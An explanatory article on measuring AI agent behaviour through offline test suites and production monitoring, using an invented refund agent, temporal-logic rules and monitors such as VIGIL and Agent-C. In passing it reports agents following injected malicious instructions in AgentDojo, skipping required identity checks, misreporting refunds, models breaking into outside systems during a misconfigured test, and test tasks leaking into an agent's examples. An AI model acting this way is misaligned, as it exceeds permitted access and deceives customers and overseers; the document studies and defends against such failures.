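# Measuring AI agent behaviour offline and online: specification tests, production monitoring and the signals that suit each

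## What offline evaluation and online monitoring each ask about an agent

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search the web, and they check the agents' behaviour in two settings. In *offline evaluation*, a tester runs or scores the agent on inputs the tester chose, with no effect on real users. In *online monitoring*, a company observes the agent in production as it handles users' requests. Both can produce a percentage of failed runs, but the offline figure describes behaviour on the tester's inputs, while the online figure describes behaviour on the requests users bring.

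Take an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, ask a supervisor for approval and send money back. The shop gives it three rules:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
2. Get approval for any refund above $100.
3. Never tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not.

Together the rules make up a *behavioural specification*, a statement of what the agent should or should not do in given circumstances, which people can use to judge a run. A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at one request from a tester or a customer. Each run produces a *trace*, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, tool results and timings, and an *outcome*, the state of the world afterwards.

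The rule about honest reporting depends on separating the trace from the outcome. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into the test environment for a customer-service agent at the Chinese company Meituan. In that environment, a refund exists only if the simulated business system executed it, whatever the agent told the customer.

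Suppose a customer who has not proved her identity asks the shop for a $40 refund. Whether the agent does what it should is a normative question, and nobody can answer it without a rule. A manager looking at last week's traffic may instead have descriptive questions, such as how many refunds the agent made, how many tool calls a typical run took, and whether either number has changed. These questions can have exact answers before anyone has decided what the numbers should be. If the average run goes from six tool calls to nine, the count alone does not show whether the agent has started to loop or has been checking orders more carefully since the last policy update.

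*Operational monitoring* is the continuous observation of what a deployed agent does, how often, and whether that is changing. This is mostly descriptive, but norms about what the agent should do tend to enter early. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) write that monitoring begins by defining the system's expected behaviour. "Expected" can mean either required or merely usual. For example, an agent that has skipped the identity check in 3% of refunds every week since launch is breaking its rules, even though this is its usual behaviour.

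The methods are older than language models. Software testers have long compared a program's output on chosen inputs with the required output, and web companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a product on live users. Part of the vocabulary comes from runtime verification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes this field as the study of how to observe a running system and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) points out that "verification" implies a notion of correctness, whereas "monitoring" suggests only that someone is observing behaviour.

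### Checks between free text and proof

A *signal* is any information about an agent's behaviour that can be computed from a trace, an outcome or a user's reaction. Most of the signals that matter for agents fall between free-text policies and mathematical proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys specification methods across this range, from natural-language constitutions to temporal logic. Under a free-text policy such as "handle refunds fairly", each reader has to decide what counts as a breach. A mathematical proof removes that judgement but needs a precise model of the system. Bollig describes model checking as establishing that a property holds on all executions of such a model, but a language model in open conversation with customers does not come with one.

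A *semi-formal signal* has a written, repeatable rule but no proof that the rule captures the intended behaviour. Examples include a scoring rubric and a detector that flags any run in which the agent makes the same tool call five times. For the identity rule, the shop might write a code assertion that, in every trace, a call to the identity tool comes before any call to the refund tool. Anyone who applies the assertion to the same trace gets the same answer, but it would pass a run in which the identity check failed and the agent paid out anyway. If the shop tightened the assertion to require a successful check, it would still pass a run in which the agent verified one customer and refunded another.

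"Semi-formal signal" is a description rather than an established term, but "semi-formal" has been used before. Requirements engineers use it for notations such as UML diagrams, which people can read and software can check for consistency. *NormCode* (2025) applies it to a planning language for AI that sits between ordinary prose and code.

A *grader* is the code, model or person that applies a rule to score a run, and a model in this role is a *judge*. A *suite* is a fixed, versioned collection of offline test tasks with their graders. A check is *reference-based* if it needs a known right answer or an expected final state. For example, whether the customer deserved her $40 may depend on whether the parcel arrived, which a tester can set in advance but a shop may never learn. The identity assertion is *reference-free* because it needs only the trace and the policy in force. All three of the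 shop's rules allow reference-free checks, since the trace holds both the refund tool's result and the agent's message to the customer.

### Who supplies the inputs, and whether there is a norm

A measurement is offline or online depending on who supplies the agent's inputs, and normative or descriptive depending on whether anyone judges the run against a norm. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. It is easy to confuse offline with normative and online with descriptive because tests usually have pass marks and production dashboards usually show counts.

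The familiar case is a specification test run on inputs chosen by a tester. Anthropic's guide outlines one for a refund request. To pass, the agent must make a tool call to verify the customer's identity and issue a refund of at most $100, and the refund record must read "processed". A shop using this test could add a task in which an unverified customer says the refund is urgent, and fail every run in which money leaves the account.

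The same sketch also logs the number of turns, tool calls and tokens without setting a pass mark for them, so these are descriptive measurements on a tester's inputs. A loop count taken in a suite is also descriptive. The shop can record how often the agent repeats an order lookup and compare two versions of the agent without having decided how much repetition is too much. Adding a limit is enough to turn such a measurement into a test, as Anthropic's sketch does by also limiting the number of turns to ten.

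A specification check can also run on live traffic. The shop could apply its identity assertion to every trace from the previous day and list the refunds that broke the rule. Commey (2026) notes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that teams can log in production the same checks that they run in a test harness. At Meituan, Jiang and colleagues use an outside language model to screen live conversations around the clock, and they count a case as a failure only after an independent review against the applicable policy confirms it.

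Online monitoring also describes live traffic. In an early snapshot of Meituan's traffic, a single scenario accounted for 37.8% of conversations. That figure is useful for deciding which situations a test suite should contain, though it does not show that the agent did anything wrong. Naveed and colleagues list other agent properties that companies monitor, including tool-call errors, run duration and cost.

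Keeping the distinctions apart also resolves an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's guide. According to its comparison of methods, production monitoring provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform" but also "lacks ground truth for grading". Both statements are correct, because live records show what the agent did with customers' requests but often not whether it was the right thing to do.

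### The word "online"

The meanings of "offline" and "online" vary considerably between fields and within the literature on agents. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "offline" only for static datasets prepared in advance, and "online" for reactive simulation, human participants and live monitoring. There is a case for grouping simulation with live use, because a simulated customer who responds to the agent can bring out failures that a fixed script cannot.

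On the definitions above, simulation is still offline because it affects no real user. The tester also decides how often each kind of customer appears, so a failure rate measured in simulation may not match the rate among real customers. Jiang and colleagues report that the failure rate of their in-house model fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of retraining. The model serves real customers, but these percentages come from inspecting simulated test conversations. A reader who thinks of simulation as "online" could easily mistake 1.97% for the share of real customers whom the agent failed.

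Other uses of "online" and "offline" depend on timing or on the judge's role. In runtime verification, an online monitor checks a system while it executes and an offline monitor inspects the recorded trace afterwards, according to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017). By that definition, the shop's next-day check of live traces would be offline, but it counts as online monitoring here because customers made the requests and real money moved. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), the "online" judge is a character that takes part in a simulated household while the simulation runs, without any users. In research on recommender systems, "online" refers to live A/B tests and "offline" to historical user logs, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains.

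The phrase "in production" doesn't reliably indicate online evaluation either. *AlphaEval* (2026) is subtitled "Evaluating Agents in Production", but it is a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from seven companies. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies 574 past runs of a benchmark on an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. That benchmark is offline even though the agent is live, because its questions do not arrive from users as they work.

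### The two settings side by side

| | Offline evaluation | Online monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | The tester writes, selects or simulates them | Users bring them |
| Right answer available | Often, because the tester can fix the facts of the case | Usually not, though reference-free checks still work |
| Repeatability | The same task can run many times from a clean start | Each request happens once, in conditions that nobody can fully restore |
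| Real consequences | None for users | Money, service and trust |
| Population a rate refers to | Runs of the suite, in a mix the tester set | Runs in a stated stretch of live traffic |

Being able to repeat a test matters more with agents than with ordinary programs. Commey notes that a language model may give slightly different outputs to an identical prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. A tester can give the agent the $40 request twenty times and count how often it wrongly agrees. In production the customer asks once, so a correct refusal doesn't show how reliably the agent would refuse the same request again.

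Controlling the inputs also makes it easier to identify what causes a change in behaviour. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) describe holding a task fixed, changing one thing and attributing any difference in behaviour to that change. They argue that observation in deployment picks up drift and rare failures that appear only at production volume, but does not establish causation. They propose how to measure agents and leave the empirical benchmark to later work.

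A related advantage of tests is that they can make a situation occur, and an experiment by Ryu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They scored simulated family members on 32 criteria of social behaviour. A judge that only read the recorded logs found enough evidence for a pass or fail verdict in 56% of evaluations, while a judge that could enter the scene and provoke the relevant situation did so in 92%. On criteria about conflict, the figures were 19% and 100%, because quarrels seldom arose unprompted. Agreement with human labels also rose, from 33% to 70%, so the extra verdicts were not just guesses, though many were still wrong. Both judges worked in a simulation, so the experiment does not directly compare tests with live traffic. The same mechanism should still apply there, because if no customer asks for more than $100 on a given day, that day's traces contain no evidence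 about the approval rule.

Offline results still can't substitute for live ones, and research on monitoring itself rarely includes live evaluation. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of them tested it on a live system, while 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions and the other 45 did not formally test it at all.

The last row of the table causes the most trouble in practice. A *violation rate* is the share of runs in a stated population that break a stated rule, and it can change a great deal when only the population changes. Suppose the shop's suite has 200 tasks, run once each, and in 100 of them an unverified customer presses for a refund. The agent grants the refund in 10, so its violation rate for the identity rule is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Live requests of this kind are much rarer, say 2% of the total. That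 share is a *base rate*, which is how common a behaviour is in the population being examined. Out of 10,000 live requests, 200 would be of this kind. If the agent still granted one in ten of them, it would make 20 forbidden refunds, a violation rate of 0.2%.

The agent is equally weak in both cases, but the two rates differ by a factor of 25. The 5% reflects a tester's decision to fill half the suite with hard cases, and the 0.2% depends on who happened to write in. Jiang and colleagues use the same procedure for live and offline inspection but have a rule that the two never share cases or denominators. They treat the live rate as "a monitoring signal over shifting traffic" and use the fixed test set to compare versions of the model.

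## Turning an intended behaviour into something that can be checked

A violation rate is only as clear as the rule behind it, and most rules start as ambiguous sentences. Even a relatively clear rule, such as "Verify the customer's identity before any refund", leaves open whether store credit is a refund, whether a check from last week still counts, and whether the agent breaks the rule if it tries to pay an unverified customer but the payment system blocks the payment. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how an agent should handle edge cases, and that writing the tests forces them to resolve the disagreement.

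### From a sentence to a rule

The shop can first choose one behaviour, then list what it can observe of it, decide what counts as a violation, and choose how formally to write the rule. It helps to start with a narrow behaviour. A rule such as "handle refunds properly" mixes identity, approval, amount and tone, so a failed run doesn't show which of them went wrong.

For the identity rule, the trace records every message and the agent's calls to the identity and refund tools, with their arguments and results, and the database records the refunds. Neither shows who is typing, so "verified" has to mean "passed the shop's check". *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) takes a similar approach to consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In its system, only the application's consent form or ledger can create a consent event, so a user's remark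 that she agreed yesterday does not count.

Checking that something did not happen also requires a complete record. The absence of an identity check from the trace is evidence of a violation only if every identity check is recorded there. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that its monitor missed for this reason. The agent was supposed to check an archive before deleting the original file, but it ran a script that wrote the archive and deleted the file, and the trace showed only a single call to the script.

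Deciding what counts as a violation mostly means settling the edge cases. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, grade forbidden steps by whether the step succeeded, the agent attempted it and then corrected itself, or something caught it beforehand. The shop might count only refunds that went through and tally refused attempts separately. Its rule would then be that the agent commits a violation if it refunds an order without an earlier successful identity check on that order's customer in the same run.

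### One rule written four ways

The least formal version is a rubric for a judge: "Fail the run if the agent refunded an order before confirming that the person asking was the customer who placed it. Answer 'unknown' if the trace does not settle this." Anthropic recommends an "unknown" option so that the judge does not invent an answer. A judge can recognise evidence not listed in advance, such as a supervisor's note that she has already confirmed the customer's identity by phone. It can also give different verdicts on the same trace if run twice, so the shop has to measure the judge's errors before relying on its counts.

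An assertion on the final state inspects the database after the run instead of the trace. For example, it can check that every new refund belongs to a customer marked "verified". This works however the agent made the refund, even through a script. But the final state doesn't show the order of events, so an agent that pays the refund first and verifies the customer afterwards still passes the check.

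A rule over tool calls can specify their order. The simplest such rule is the shop's original code assertion, which requires only that an identity call come before any refund call.

The most formal version is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when:

□ ∀c ( refund(c) → ◆ verified(c) )

- □ means "at every step of the trace".
- ∀c means "for every customer c".
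- refund(c) is true at a step where the agent successfully refunds an order belonging to c.
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- ◆ means "at this step or an earlier one".
- verified(c) is true at a step where an identity check on c succeeds.

In words, the agent refunds a customer only if that customer has already passed an identity check. A monitor can look for violations, which are refunds to customers who have not yet passed a check. The formula for a violation is refund(c) ∧ ¬◆ verified(c), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

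The table applies the four versions to six invented runs. The rubric column assumes that the judge reads the trace correctly.

| What happens in the run | Rubric | Final state | Tool-call rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with no identity check | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The check fails and the agent refunds anyway | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The agent checks one customer and refunds another | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
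| Refund first, successful check afterwards | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A supervisor verifies the customer by phone and marks her record; the agent refunds | Passes | Passes | False alarm | False alarm |
| A customer passes the check, then says her neighbour is taking over the chat; the neighbour gets the refund | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The formula beats the tool-call rule here only because it includes two more conditions, which a programmer could add to the code. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) concede in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that ordinary code that tracks past events could make the same checks as their formulas. The logic gives them a rule with a fixed meaning, which a general-purpose monitor can run without new code for each application.

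The phone call is a false alarm only if the shop accepts checks made by phone, and the shop has to decide that itself because more logic won't settle it. If it does accept them, it should widen verified(c) to include a supervisor's mark. If it doesn't, the formula was right and the rubric was too lenient.

### Precedence, response and absence

Many rules about agents follow one of three patterns. *Precedence* means one event may happen only after another, as with the identity check and the refund. *Response* means one event must eventually follow another, as when the shop wants a confirmation email sent for every refund. *Absence* means an event must never happen, such as a refund to a card the customer did not use for the purchase.

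Li and colleagues built a monitor, VIGIL, whose policy language has a form for each of the three. VIGIL first turns every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and a short record of the output. A policy then specifies which events it applies to and their required order. A precedence policy, for example, requires an earlier event of one kind before every event of the restricted kind. Additional forms limit how many events may pass before a response, or forbid certain events between a trigger and the event that resolves it.

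A policy can also use a variable to require two events to share a value. The identity rule would require a successful identity check with customer = x before a successful refund with customer = x. When Li and colleagues removed the step that makes arguments like these available to the rules, the share of violating runs that VIGIL flagged fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rules use five predicates: Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. Each predicate translates into first-order logic. A rule can also depend on the output of an earlier call or on the system's records. In the paper's retail example, the agent may fetch an order's details only if it has already successfully looked up the user by email and the order belongs to that user.

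Before(refund, check) requires a check only if there is a refund, whereas Seq(check, refund) requires both calls to occur, in that order. If the shop used Seq for its identity rule, every run in which the agent correctly refused a refund would fail.

Precedence has the opposite weakness, because an agent that never refunds anybody always complies with it. The shop therefore also needs to check that customers entitled to a refund get one.

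### Verdicts on an unfinished run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language in which the same rule can either score a completed trace or check the trace so far before each tool call executes. Checking an unfinished trace, however, requires more possible verdicts than "pass" and "fail".

Suppose the agent refunds a customer at 10:02 and the shop requires a confirmation email within ten minutes. If no email has been sent by 10:07, the verdict is "undecided" because the agent still has time to comply. If the email is still missing after 10:12, the verdict becomes "violated". Without a deadline, a missing email would leave the verdict "undecided" until the run ended.

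In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) use four verdicts, splitting "undecided" into two. A rule is *permanently satisfied* if nothing that happens later can break it, and *currently satisfied* if the trace complies so far but a later event could change that. It is *currently violated* if the trace does not yet comply but still could, as with the missing email at 10:07, and *permanently violated* if nothing that happens later can repair it.

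The identity rule, by contrast, is currently satisfied from the start of the run because no refund has happened yet. A refund without a prior identity check permanently violates it, even if the check happens five minutes later. VIGIL therefore judges prohibitions and preconditions on the trace so far, and waits until the run ends to judge obligations that depend on a later step. Agent-C accepts an unfinished trace as long as a compliant ending is still possible. Kamath and colleagues point out that rejecting a trace merely because a later step could break a rule would be too strict, since that step may never come.

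A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict early by working out which endings remain possible. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives the example of an agent that always bookmarks the cheapest concert ticket it has seen. Suppose the monitor is checking whether the agent will end up with a particular ticket priced at €100. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper one, the monitor can rule that out, even though more offers may arrive. This reasoning can take a lot of computation, and for rules with arithmetic no method works in every case.

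Undecided cases can distort a live figure. Suppose that by noon the agent has made 1,000 refunds, one per run, and 30 have no confirmation email. Counting all 30 as violations gives a rate of 3%. But 40 of the refunds, including 18 of the 30 without an email, happened in the last ten minutes. Leaving out all 40 gives 12 violations in 960 runs, or 1.25%. The shop should leave out all 40, because leaving out only the 18 would keep recent successes while dropping recent cases that may turn into failures.

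Rules without a deadline also need a definition of when a run ends, because a customer who stops replying may have left or may come back in an hour. If the shop closes a run after 30 minutes of silence, that time limit is part of the specification.

### Where structural rules stop

Kekatos and colleagues divide policies into four classes according to what a monitor needs to know.

| Class | What the monitor needs | Refund example |
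|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call alone | No refund above $500 |
| Relational | Data from earlier in the trace | The refund goes to the customer who passed the check |
| Metric | The time since earlier events | The identity check is less than 30 minutes old |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of a message | The agent does not say that a refund has gone through when it has not |

One study tested how well formal rules detect harmful behaviour in runs that other researchers had recorded. The rules were written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular people or objects and to elapsed time. The five general rules each required approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out.

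The rules flagged 71.8% of the recordings in STAC, a set of 483 chains of ordinary-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which the material agents read may contain malicious instructions. In its recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider that rate too high for automatic blocking, but usable for choosing runs that a person should review.

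The detection figures provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals. If nobody approves a payment, a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. As Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts. The shop's $100 rule would have the same problem if supervisors gave approval in hallway conversations, which the traces wouldn't record.

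A relational rule did better when the traces contained the information it needed. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general payment rule flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data, caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. Successful attacks were 2.9 times as likely to be flagged as harmless runs under the narrower rule, compared with 1.8 times under the general one. The harmless-run rates come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the narrower rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general one.

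The evidence on metric rules is weaker. None of the attack benchmarks recorded times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, the monitor accepted an action 12 hours after consent and flagged the same action after 48 hours. These results show that the logic can express the rule, but they don't measure how often agents break such rules.

Structural rules cannot check policies that depend on what a text means. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as bad advice or leaked private information, where the harm lies in the meaning of the text.

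Checking a rule that looks structural can also depend on what people's words mean. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, the agent must ask before changing a customer's data. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records the customer's approval, so a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss it. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 τ-bench traces and found that in 52.5% of them, the user gave permission in words before the agent made a change.

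The shop's rule about honest reporting has one part that code can check and one that calls for a judge. Code can read the tool result to see whether a refund succeeded, but whether "you're all set, the money's on its way" tells the customer that the refund has gone through is a question of meaning. The shop can give a judge only that question and have code compare the answer with the tool result. Sharma and colleagues recommend this division, with code handling whatever a machine can check exactly and a judge handling the rest.

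Results from VIGIL suggest that relying on a language model judge for every check would be a mistake when violations depend on the order of events. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with a judge that read the whole trace, using 152 labelled runs, of which 72 broke a policy. VIGIL flagged 69 of the 72 and raised 8 false alarms on the other 80. The judge flagged 48 and raised 5 false alarms. On AgentDojo, where a single action often reveals the violation, the two performed about equally well.

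### Translating policies into rules

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several systems use a language model to derive them from existing text. Sharma and colleagues built AgentPex on the idea that an agent's prompt already contains much of its specification. AgentPex gives a model the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, and prompts it to list only the rules stated explicitly. The model sorts the rules by type: how the agent should respond, what order it should do things in, which tool sequences are forbidden, and which arguments are valid. For an airline agent, this produced 68 rules about responses and 36 about order.

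AgentPex also uses the customer's request to predict a plan and, when it knows the database's starting state, the final state. Judges then compare the trace with all of this and score each part from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score on any part that AgentPex treats as critical, so good grammar can't make up for a booking that the agent should have refused.

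Translating a policy into rules can itself introduce errors. Sharma and colleagues checked ten extracted rules by hand and found that nine were fully faithful to the prompt and one had lost a condition. VIGIL, which also uses a language model to translate policies, dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, and the monitor then flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

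People can also lose part of a policy when they write it as a formula. One retail policy in the Agent-C paper allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". The formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing "gift_card", but it doesn't check that the customer already has the card, so that part of the policy depends on the refund tool. Another policy in the paper lets the agent identify users by email address or by name and zip code, but the example formula covers only email. On its own, it would reject a customer whom the agent had properly identified by name and zip code.

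One way to look for mistakes is to write the policy more than once and compare the results. Kahani and colleagues did this for four GDPR principles: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. They wrote the rules in Python, for use inside the agent; in Rego, a policy language that auditors can run on stored traces; and in metric first-order temporal logic. The Python and temporal-logic versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 traces in one comparison, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 in another.

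This is good evidence that the three programs implement the same policy, but not that the policy is a correct reading of the law, because a misreading would pass into all three. Another test in the paper addresses that question more directly. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles, but not their own rules or code, and asked it to label 251 cases that a separate structural check had counted as violations. The model agreed with the check on 88% of the cases overall, but on only 71% of those about consent. Kahani and colleagues attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to use a support channel for something else.

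In a similar case from Kekatos and colleagues, four monitoring programs, including one with a mathematically verified core, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. But all four used the same preprocessed log, in which a keyword list determined which tools counted as risky and which as approvals. An earlier version of that list wrongly classified some read-only tools as approvals, an error that comparing the monitors' results would not have exposed.

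Suppose the shop counts someone as "verified" if they only type an email address that appears on an order. The shop could write this rule in three languages and get identical verdicts on every trace, but it would still pay anyone who knows a customer's email address. To find the problem, somebody has to read a sample of passing runs and check whether the shop meant to pay those people.

### Grading the path or the outcome

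A serious objection to much of this is that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not expect. Teams often want to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, but Anthropic considers this too rigid and advises that it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". In one of its examples, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while trying to book a flight. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

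Many well-known benchmarks judge agents mainly by the end state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) lists τ-bench among them, along with benchmarks for fixing software and using websites, and notes that they typically leave out how the agent got there. Such benchmarks can miss procedural violations. Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces that three older models produced on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect outcome score.

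The 83% figure sounds worse than it is. In one of the perfect runs, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate flight bookings, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged the agent for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The last of these checks came from the plan that AgentPex had predicted. Across all the model's traces, writing and calling a tool in the same message accounted for 449 of the 723 violations. The prompt forbade this, but it often made no difference to the customer.

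Other violations were more serious. The model o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times and changed customers' accounts anyway. AgentPex detected no such cases in the other two models. Only checking that individual rule revealed the problem. All three models succeeded on about 40% of their tasks, so outcome scores did not distinguish them, and o4-mini scored highest of the three for following the required order of steps.

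Path checks cannot replace outcome checks, because an agent can be polite, ask for confirmation and still leave the wrong flight in the database. Sharma and colleagues tested whether AgentPex's score for following response rules could identify runs that failed τ²-bench. At one cut-off, the score flagged 48% of these runs.

The reply to Anthropic's objection is that some steps are required for their own sake. Elkoussy and Perez argue that in safety-critical settings the procedure is part of what makes an answer correct. If an agent pays a refund without checking the customer's identity and the customer is genuine, the outcome is fine only by luck, because the agent would have paid an impostor too. Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test includes the identity check as a required tool call, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

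A path check can constrain only part of the path. Suppose a refund takes five tool calls: look up the order, read the refund policy, check identity, pay, and add a note to the account. These calls can occur in 120 orders. A test that requires one exact sequence rejects 119, including many that would serve the customer equally well. A test that requires only that the identity check come before payment rejects 60.

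Sharma and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a prompt tells the agent to use a calculator tool but the agent does the sum itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 11 times. If the sum is right, the agent has saved time, but somebody may have added the instruction because earlier sums were wrong. The prompt alone often doesn't show whether an instruction is mandatory or advice, so Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers mark the difference explicitly.

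The shop can decide which steps to require by asking whether it would still object to a skipped step if the result had turned out well. It would object to a missing identity check or approval, so a run that lacks either should fail regardless of the outcome. It probably wouldn't mind if the agent read the refund policy after looking up the order instead of before, so it can record the sequence to describe how the agent works without failing the run.

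## Running the checks in an offline suite

With its rules in checkable form, the shop can test the agent before customers use it. Each task in its suite consists of an opening message, a starting database, a set of graders and, usually, a second language model that plays the customer. The tester also decides the facts of the case. In one task, the woman asking for a $40 refund is not the person who placed the order, so the database should end with no new refund. A grader can check this after every run.

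### Collecting tasks and their answers

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small suite can detect them. Developers can also write down the checks they already make by hand before each release.

Each task should have a *reference solution*, a known working result that passes every grader. For a customer entitled to her $40, the shop could script the correct tool calls and run the graders on the result. If the graders fail it, the task is broken. Anthropic also recommends making tasks clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

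A common fault is a requirement that appears only in the grader. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. The research group METR found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but whose graders required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost marks. If a capable model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task rather than the model.

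A suite also needs cases where the behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind might have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Likewise, the shop should pair its tasks about refusing unverified customers with tasks about paying verified ones.

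These tasks are most informative in pairs that differ in one respect. The shop can keep the order, the amount and the customer's messages the same and change only whether the identity check succeeds. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 runs after a successful check and in 18 of 20 after a failed one, the check hardly affects its decision.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran comparisons like these on 15 models, using customer-service and general assistant tasks. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats. Most models performed well despite the tool failures and format changes, but many did worse when only the wording changed. The shop could therefore include several versions of each request, such as "refund my order" and "I want my money back".

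### Provoking behaviour that seldom occurs

Testers can use an offline suite to create situations that are too rare or too harmful to wait for in production. They can make the payment tool fail halfway through a refund, or have a simulated fraudster ask for someone else's money, without anyone losing anything. Other situations depend on how a conversation develops, so a fixed opening message may not produce them.

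Ryu and colleagues built a simulated household in which the judge creates such situations by playing a member of the family. The judge reads background information about the other characters, plans a situation that would test one criterion, and decides in advance what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence. It then creates the situation through ordinary conversation, for example by asking another character to fetch a coffee. It checks both whether the character agrees and whether the coffee arrives. If the evidence is still insufficient, it tries a different approach.

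This judge identified 60% of the failures that human labellers had marked. A judge that read the recorded logs a single time identified 8%, and one that could also search them identified 32%. All three used the same model and the same verdict definitions, which suggests that the improvement came from better evidence.

Ryu and colleagues warn that an evaluator's wording can give away the answer. A simulated customer who says "I know you can't pay me until I've verified my identity" reminds the agent of the rule. The test would be harder if the customer failed the identity check, offered a plausible excuse and then said her rent was due. Their system rejects probes that hint at the desired behaviour or perform it for the agent under test.

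### Resetting the environment

Every run should start from the same state. Suppose the agent wrongly pays the $40 in the first run and nobody resets the database. In the second run, it sees that the order has already been refunded, declines to pay again, and passes a task it would otherwise have failed again. Anthropic saw a similar problem in its tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (a record of code changes) left by earlier attempts.

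The computing resources need to stay fixed too. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing many Python packages, while others write the mathematics themselves. Anthropic found that under a tight memory limit, the installation crashes the environment before the agent starts writing its solution. The limit therefore partly determines which models pass. A company that tests with more memory than it uses in production may get a misleadingly good result.

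Information about the test can also reach the agent through its own files. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-hosted public comparison of agents, withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Testers therefore need to verify that a test environment is isolated.

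### Repeating each task

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even from an identical start. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three coding models, each with two *scaffolds* (the software that turns a model into an agent) and two temperature settings, and ran each combination on the whole benchmark ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

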